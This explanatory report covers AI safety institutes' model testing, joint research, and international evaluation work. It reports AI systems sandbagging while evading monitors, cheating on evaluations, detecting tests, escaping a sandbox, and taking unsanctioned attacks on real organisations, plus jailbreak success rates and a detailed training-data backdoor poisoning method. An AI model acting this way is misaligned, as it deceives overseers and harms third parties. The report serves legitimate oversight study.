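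A very worrying model could therefore need more than a month of testing, which many testers don't get. The plan also relies on quick tests to show when thorough ones are needed, so if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the thorough ones. The institute called it an open question how far a quick test can substitute for a thorough one.

Testers can easily miss an ability. To draw out what a model can do, they need good prompts, suitable settings, extra training and the right tools, and a determined user with months to spare may find abilities they missed in two weeks. In 2026 the UK AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use also changes which tasks it can solve, and even how fast AI appears to be improving.

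A capable model might also underperform on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company pushed its model to do this, and the model's monitors did not detect it. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the tests don't show that Astra underperforms on purpose unprompted. But they mean that a tester can no longer rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch deliberate underperformance.

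Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that cheats can score higher than its skill deserves. In July 2026 the UK AISI said it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Models can also detect that they are in a government test, and may then behave better than they would elsewhere. In another experiment, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide the surroundings from it, but the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

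### Reporting, repair and retest

The institute reports privately to the developer, ideally before launch, and has to decide how much to reveal. The engineers need enough detail to know what to fix, but if the institute shares every question and attack, the company can patch those particular cases and leave the underlying weakness alone. In 2024, the UK AISI had not settled how much to share or how to tell a company about findings that involve national security.

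The developer decides how to respond to the institute's findings. It might train the model again, add a filter, restrict who can use it, or judge the risk acceptable and launch on schedule. All but the last produce a slightly different system from the one the institute examined, so the findings strictly apply only to the earlier version. A retest would solve this, but there may not be time for one before launch. Developers do some retesting themselves. OpenAI, for example, checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Such checks catch old vulnerabilities that have returned but reveal little about new ones.

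After testing a model, the institute may publish all, some, or none of its findings. Published results don't certify that the model is safe. The UK AISI considered the science not yet mature enough for an outside tester to declare a model safe.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, temporary access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other with methods and interpretation. They first tried their set-up on practice tasks, read the output to find and fix faults in the set-up, and then ran the full set of tasks. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. They published the findings four weeks after the release.

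To test hacking ability, the British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Its experts rated each by the experience a person would need, and a challenge counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. The model solved 90% of those suited to a technically skilled person with no security background. At the next level, for an "apprentice" with one to three years in the field, it solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model. There were only 14 challenges at this level, so the new model had solved five and the other four. The American institute used 40 public challenges and found the new model slightly behind, at 32.5% against 35%, which was also a difference of one challenge. The institutes warned that such small gaps might fall within the margin of error, and these results show no detectable difference from the upgrade.

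In biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. The model did worse than human experts on most of them, but slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software. Without that software, it would have looked less able. The questions covered ordinary research, not biological weapons, so they were at best an indirect measure of the danger. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

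The institutes also tested how well the model could do software and AI work. In one American test it had to improve other AI models, and on average it achieved 57% of the best improvement that humans had managed. The best comparison model achieved 48%.

The safeguards did badly against existing jailbreaks. The British institute reused an attack it had prepared against the previous version of the model, without changing it. The new version complied with 78% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. The American institute got helpful answers to most of its harmful requests. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same problem.

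Several of the usual difficulties appeared in this test. British staff had to fix serious faults in their tools after results from the full run had started coming in, and to count by hand some correct answers that the software had rejected for their format. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. They expected users to find better techniques and more thorough jailbreaks after the release. They also noted that they had tested a pre-release version, and that an updated one might score differently.

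### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much the models and the tests had changed in 18 months. Anthropic had limited access to the model to selected organisations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the institute's results.

The institute still used capture-the-flag challenges but had added harder ones at "practitioner" and "expert" level. It ran each challenge five times, with up to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at this level 73% of the time.

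Single challenges test skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

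Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so the result of three out of ten partly reflects the budget the institute chose. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result reveals little about how well it would attack the industrial part.

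The simulations were also easier than a real attack. The testers had given the model access to the network, there were no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute plans to build simulations with active defences, because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

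About a month later, the institute had results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With so few attempts, luck may explain some of the improvement. But anyone who had concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the industrial simulation was wrong by mid-May, although the model's name hadn't changed.

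| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | US and UK institutes | UK AISI |
| Subjects in the published results | Biology, hacking, software and AI work, safeguards | Hacking |
| Most demanding hacking test | Single challenges | Simulated attack in 32 steps |
| Main hacking results | 90% at non-expert level, 36% at apprentice level | 73% at expert level; 3 of 10 complete attacks |
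| Scoring of challenges | At least one success in ten attempts | Average success rate |
| Form of publication | Long technical report and summary | Blog post |

The scores aren't directly comparable, and the difference in scoring makes the change look smaller than it was. In 2024, one success in ten attempts counted as a pass, while the 2026 score is an average over all attempts on much harder challenges. But the 2026 post gives the public a less complete picture, covering the main results for one subject, while the 2024 report explains the tasks, the grading and the testers' own mistakes in detail.

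### The American route in 2026

The US government now has two routes for testing models before release. The older one is the US center's agreements with developers. The center, then called CAISI, extended these agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

These agreements solve some of the testing problems of 2024. Testers who get a model without safeguards don't have to break through them before measuring the model's underlying capabilities, and in a classified setting they can use tasks based on secret information. But a company's engineers may not be allowed to see everything the testers learned, which would make it harder to fix any problems the testers found.

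President Trump created the second route on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). This route covers only models' hacking ability. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access before anyone else and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and strengthen their defences.

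Trump's AI executive order provides for government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts of this period are often imprecise. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* says that the order asks companies to submit models 30 days before release, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes access for up to 30 days before release.

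Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government only two. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government might therefore have more than 30 days before a public launch, or far fewer.

The order also doesn't require a developer to wait for the results or to act on them. It states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed a compulsory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI.

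The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House said they had finished on time. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to set the terms on which the government handles a model, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of a rogue employee. The White House reviewed it with companies on 4 August, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't check whether the final terms kept the order's 30-day period.

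Governments rely on persuasion to get companies to participate. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in June the White House was publicly urging Meta to join the companies that already submitted their models for review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on developers for money. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time. With a maximum of 30 days, the delay could be a serious problem, unless the centres mostly check the benchmark in advance and leave the individual models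 to the agencies.

A more basic limitation is the order's focus on hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might never count as a covered frontier model. The government would then have to learn about it through the US center, whose parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role under the order.

### What testing has changed

The UK AISI's record of more than 30 models tested, with vulnerabilities reported in every system, shows a lot of activity.

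The number of flaws an institute finds does not show what would have happened without its test. The company's own staff might have found the same flaw a week later, or criminals might never have found it. A simple count also gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. And if every system has vulnerabilities, finding one reveals little about whether a model is safer than its rivals. An institute could better measure its contribution by recording which flaws the developer already knew about and which fixes still worked when it retested the model.

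Developers do give the institutes some credit. In September 2025, OpenAI published an update on its work with the UK AISI and the US center. According to a summary, brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the company gave testers non-public tools and design details, and built special test configurations in response to the UK AISI's results. Its main lesson is that outside evaluation speeds up a company's own security improvements. This is plausible, because outsiders with inside information can look for flaws the designers didn't think of. But both sides have an interest in describing the partnership as a success.

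In the test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the British institute's attack still worked, whatever Anthropic knew about it. The attack had worked on the previous version almost 99% of the time at the first attempt, so the upgrade resisted it somewhat better. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had improved the safeguards, because attacks generally work best on the model they were designed for.

Some of the benefit of testing doesn't depend on the developer. When the UK AISI published its Mythos results, it advised organisations that might face such a model to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems carefully and keep logs. This is standard advice, but evidence that an AI can take over a poorly defended network may persuade more managers to follow it. Following it also protects organisations against models that no government has tested.

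### When the test itself causes harm

In 2026 the UK AISI failed to contain the dangerous abilities it was testing. It disclosed that during a routine evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". On 23 October it published an examination of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack without being told to. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

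The institute treated the episode partly as a failure of alignment, because the model did something its operators had not authorized. But the evaluator chooses the task, the tools and the limits of the test environment, and is responsible for noticing when an agent goes beyond them. The institute had announced security changes to its frontier model tests on 1 October and said that more work remained.

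It had already taken precautions against this danger, but they were not enough. In March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in July it described using frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own research platform.

Anthropic reported that an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The company rated the incident as low severity. The UK AISI now also uses simulations to test whether models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

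Thorough testing makes such accidents more dangerous. To find out what a model can do, testers ask for weaker safeguards, give it hacking tools and a large budget, and let it work for long periods. Isolating the model more strictly lowers the risk but can make the test less realistic. A developer asked to hand over a helpful-only version now has good reason to ask how the institute will contain it.

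## Joint research by companies and public institutes

In joint research, a company and a public institute choose a question together, share data or staff time, and publish the answer under both names. In testing, by contrast, the institute judges a model that the company hands over. Joint research is easier to agree on because the question usually concerns many companies' models, so the institute doesn't have to pass judgement on its partner. But choosing the question together also gives companies a say in what a public body studies.

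Few projects match that description completely. Sometimes the partners can't show each other their data, and sometimes the company contributes only money.

### Google DeepMind's research agreement with the UK AISI

On 11 December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind announced a memorandum of understanding on research, alongside the company's wider memorandum with the British government. AISI and the company had already worked together on testing for two years. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company will share its "proprietary models, data and ideas" and publish joint reports. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also promises joint publications, but mentions sharing only data and ideas.

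The topic closest to earlier safety work is chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a program that keeps failing a test, and the agent writes that deleting the test would be quicker. A monitor, either a person or another AI, can read this text and step in before the agent deletes anything.

The agreement builds on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), which calls such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Korbak works at the UK AISI, and the other contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

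Many researchers doubted that a model's written reasoning was worth reading, because it often differs from the process that produced the answer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives the reply of Google DeepMind's safety team. The team argues that the written reasoning may be misleading on easy tasks, which a model can solve without writing anything down. On hard tasks, which would probably include serious sabotage, the model needs the text to reach the answer, so the important steps must appear somewhere in it.

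That argument shows only that the information is in the text, and people must still be able to understand it. At present they usually can, because models learn to write from human language. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, universities and non-profits. It describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. In one of them, developers switch to models that reason in their internal state instead of in text. The experts disagreed about whether such models would become dominant. The institute also warned that some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because many of the properties that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

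Another topic is harm to people whose chatbot does just what they ask, which Isaac and Larter call "socioaffective misalignment". For example, a lonely user might ask a companion chatbot to agree with everything and to keep talking late into the night. The model does so, and over several months the user stops seeing friends. Nobody has misused the model and it hasn't malfunctioned, so a test for dangerous knowledge or weak safeguards would miss the harm. To detect it, researchers would have to study the users as well as the model.

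The institute's announcement doesn't include this topic, but the institute calls its list "initial", so the work may start later. The institute has studied the subject, reporting in April 2026 that the way users phrase their prompts affects how much models flatter them.

The last topic is the effect of AI on work. The partners plan to simulate real tasks, have experts score and validate them, and sort them by features such as complexity, in the hope of predicting the long-term effect on jobs. The UK government conceded in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. But a simulated task shows only whether a model can do a piece of work, not how an employer will respond. If staff can finish their reports in half the time, their employer might dismiss half of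 them or ask for twice as many reports. Google also sells AI to employers, so it has an interest in which tasks count as typical.

The agreement had produced little visible output by late 2026. None of the posts on the UK AI Security Institute's *Blog* up to 26 October announces joint results from it, though a paper could have appeared without a post. Shah and Farquhar mention one study with the institute, on the difficulties of monitoring agents in real use, but don't connect it to the agreement. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, but its *AI and the future of work* describes this as an independent study, which the institute ran alongside a new government unit on the future of work. The lack of results on jobs means little yet, because less than a year is a short time for labour economics. The lack of results on written reasoning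 is more surprising, because both sides had been working on it before they signed.

The institute has since started research partnerships with ElevenLabs on the risks of AI voices and with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

### The study of poisoned training data

In a joint experiment from October 2025, the UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how easily an outsider could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data.

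Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to. An attacker could publish text that gives a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more documents. At the document length used in this experiment, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed number of documents would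 be enough for a model of any size.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each set of training data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

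Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but the researchers could measure it without further training. They gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of what it wrote, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

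The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The researchers then checked whether the result depended on this particular backdoor or stage of training.

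| | Training from scratch | Continued training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Effect of the trigger | Model writes gibberish | Model switches from English to German | Model complies with harmful requests (GPT-3.5 Turbo also tested on language switching) |
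| What they varied | Model size and amount of clean text | Poisoned share, from 0.1% to 5% | Clean examples, from 1,000 to 100,000 for Llama |

In all three settings, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

This makes the threat look worse, because an attacker needs about the same number of documents even as developers collect more web text. But the study doesn't show that anyone could corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The largest model tested was small by frontier developers' standards, and more complicated behaviour, such as making an agent steal files in certain situations, might take many more examples. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters.

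The biggest gap is whether the backdoors survive the stage after the main training, when developers teach a model to be a helpful and safe assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this stage, and they called the earlier evidence inconclusive. In their experiment with Pythia, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why.

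The study called for more work on defences, including filters that remove bad documents before training. The UK AISI has since tested filtering for a different purpose, keeping dangerous biology out of open-weight protein models. In October 2026 it reported that filtering worked, but that fine-tuning could undo it. That result doesn't show whether a filter could find 250 poisoned documents among billions of harmless ones.

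According to the paper's contribution notes, Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the main experiment, with advice from two colleagues there. Alexandra Souly of the UK AISI did most of the work on continued training and fine-tuning. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AISI ran the early experiments that led to the idea, and four others at the Turing Institute helped with design, analysis and additional experiments. Robert Kirk of the UK AISI led the writing. The group trained and tested the Pythia models on Baskerville, a publicly funded computer in Birmingham, and also used Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine in Bristol.

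The partners really did this research together. It also suited them both, because it revealed a weakness of the whole industry but gave no evidence about the safety of Claude. A study of whether Anthropic's own training data contained backdoors would have been much more delicate, because Anthropic would have had to give access to data that developers normally keep secret, and the result could have embarrassed it.

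### A nuclear safeguard built around secrets

In Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), neither side could show the other its most useful information. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which questions a weapons builder would ask, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the user conversations where those questions might come up, but it has to protect its users' privacy.

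The partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started a year of red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. The two sides then built a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to label conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or worrying. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch on 21 August 2025 and described the aim as distinguishing a scientist with questions about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

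According to Anthropic, the knowledge passed between them in several steps:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list with the company.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, they generated hundreds of artificial ones, some dangerous and some innocent.
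4. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

Anthropic therefore learned what to look for, but not necessarily why it was dangerous. The NNSA could judge the classifier without reading anyone's conversations.

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. If the total was only slightly above 300, about 80 prompts were harmless.

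Raising no false alarms on eighty prompts is a good result, but the test is not very demanding. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of innocent conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of passing it. Such a classifier could be a nuisance in real use because, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, it would raise more than 30 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught.

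The classifier produced some false alarms after Anthropic started using it on a portion of Claude's conversations. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

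Outsiders can't check much of this. They can't tell whether the list of warning signs covers the right subjects without seeing it, and publishing it would help the people it is meant to catch. The test used prompts developed from the NNSA's examples, so it shows how well Anthropic captured the agency's idea of a suspicious question. A spy who spread a request over many innocent-looking conversations might not fit that idea. Because no real weapons builder is known to have been caught or missed, even Anthropic and the NNSA can't be sure how well the classifier works against one.

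Still, the method could be useful elsewhere. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share it with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The same steps could work for biological weapons, where governments also hold secrets. The project has also helped Anthropic's business relations. The company later cited it as a success when describing plans for wider work with the Energy Department, including giving scientists access to Claude.

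### The Alignment Project

Most researchers don't work at a frontier developer or a national institute. In July 2025, the UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on alignment and control, to involve more of them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced in February 2026 that new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, from just over £15 million at the start. The public funders include Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and two British research agencies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February. The other funders are charities and investors. The government disclosed the size of only one company's contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

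The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applicants first send a short proposal. It must be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and the team must be able to carry it out. A research sponsor, who is an expert from the institute, then spends a few weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan. A separate panel assesses the full application, and a selection board makes the decision. The sponsor is not on the panel, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

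Successful teams can get computing power as well as money, which matters because many experiments on large models cost more than a university can afford. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) mentions a "substantial" computing budget with AWS and other suppliers, and dedicated hardware for work that needs extra security. Start-ups may receive venture capital instead of a grant, which gives the investor a share of the company.

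The winners work in many fields. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes explanations and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying incentive theory to AI and studying, for example, what happens if a system can be built to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

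Few results have appeared so far. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an early paper published in September 2026, examines a method of giving a model good values between general training on web text and final training as an assistant. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving both funded the work. Most other projects are probably still running, since the institute announced the grants in February and expected a typical project to last a year.

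The fund's future is uncertain. In February the government promised a second round of grants for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A one-off fund can produce good papers, but it gives universities little reason to create permanent jobs in the field.

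### Who sets the research agenda

Companies that pay for safety research have a stake in the results. They might favour work that makes their products easier to sell, or avoid questions whose answers could lead to stricter rules. They can do this through their choice of which studies to fund, without interfering with any results.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant to the Alignment Project did not affect the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could get money. The dates support this. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's contribution became public, so researchers didn't write their proposals with OpenAI in mind.

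OpenAI also argued that it needs outside research because companies have no special advantage in many kinds of work and today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. If they do, the field will need people who have been trying other approaches. This is a good argument, and it gives companies a self-interested reason to let outside researchers set their own direction.

Anthropic and AWS are a harder case because they backed the fund from the start. The rules against favouritism deal mainly with the institute's own staff and are weaker on funders. Each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" and may attach its own terms to a grant, so the money is not fully pooled. A company could give high scores to the projects it likes without breaking any rule. There is no sign that one did, but the published rules don't require funders to disclose their scores,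 so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

The institute told applicants that any limits on publishing would depend on the project and who funded it, and that investors in start-ups might have commercial secrets to protect.

The expert advisers may also have an influence. The UK AI Security Institute says they "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One of them, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and another is Bengio, whose own organisation received a grant. The institute told applicants that it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and guiding a programme is different from choosing who receives its grants. Even so, in a field this small it is hard to find advisers with no connection to the companies or the applicants.

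The grants give little support to the worry. A company that wanted quick help with its next product would have no obvious reason to choose game theory or the mathematics of training. LawZero's design uses a deliberately passive checker, which is nearly the opposite of the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But these examples are only three of the 60, and the institute picked them to show the range of the programme.

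The wording of the call may matter more than any funder's preferences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires a project to help either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or design systems that don't attempt them. Both aims assume that someone will build such systems. Applicants also had to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs". A researcher who wanted to show that a certain kind of AI can't be made safe might have qualified, but would have found it harder to promise something useful to industry. The British government chose these terms, so companies benefit from them without having to ask.

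Companies have more control over research that needs their models. OpenAI says that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing is often difficult for outsiders. Grant recipients, like government testers, need a company's permission to study an unreleased model or its training data. Google DeepMind has agreed to share some of this with the UK AISI, on topics that suit the company's expertise. If the institute wanted to study something the company did not want studied, such as flaws in how it trains Gemini, Google DeepMind could refuse to share the data, and no selection panel could overrule it.

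## Joint tests and workshops of the international network of institutes

National institutes also need to know whether they can rely on one another's tests. If Singapore and the United Kingdom test the same model and get different scores, a company can quote the better score, and each government may have to repeat the other's work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network to develop shared methods. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

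The members launched the network in San Francisco, at a meeting that also included AI developers, academics and civil society groups. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the members signed a mission statement and that the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

### What the Network can decide

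The International Network of AI Safety Institutes runs joint tests, holds workshops and publishes voluntary advice on evaluation. The Network can't make a company submit a model, and it doesn't rule on whether models are safe. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or ready for release. Governments arrange access to unreleased models separately, through agreements with companies and with each other.

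The UK is the Network's coordinator for 2026. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the role is to help members coordinate and to help guide their work on shared methods.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change only by saying that the new focus reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Politics probably played a part, since Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus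 Areas* (2026) lists its center's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. But the new name is also more accurate, because all three of the Network's joint tests had been mainly about how to test.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

For the pilot in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They mainly wanted to find out whether their results would match. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and knew that at least two of these were too easy to reveal much about a good model.

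At first, the American team got a score of 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the British team got 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to the limit on the length of answers and to the way the software extracted the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

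On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prepared the model differently. This benchmark asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model makes something up. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team worked longer on its instructions, asked the model to reason first, and got 82.7. The lower scores are roughly what a casual user would get, while the highest is what a more skilled user could get. A government that published only one of these scores would have to explain which kind of user it meant.

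The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, who were available to them.

### Ten languages

The Network presented its second joint test in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

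The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, though they translated only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran the tests, and each institute scored the answers in the languages its staff knew. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm. An AI judge scored the same answers, but the institutes used the human score when the two disagreed.

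*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but doesn't disclose which model was which. The rates in other languages were mostly slightly lower than in English and stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. Both models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, surprisingly, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

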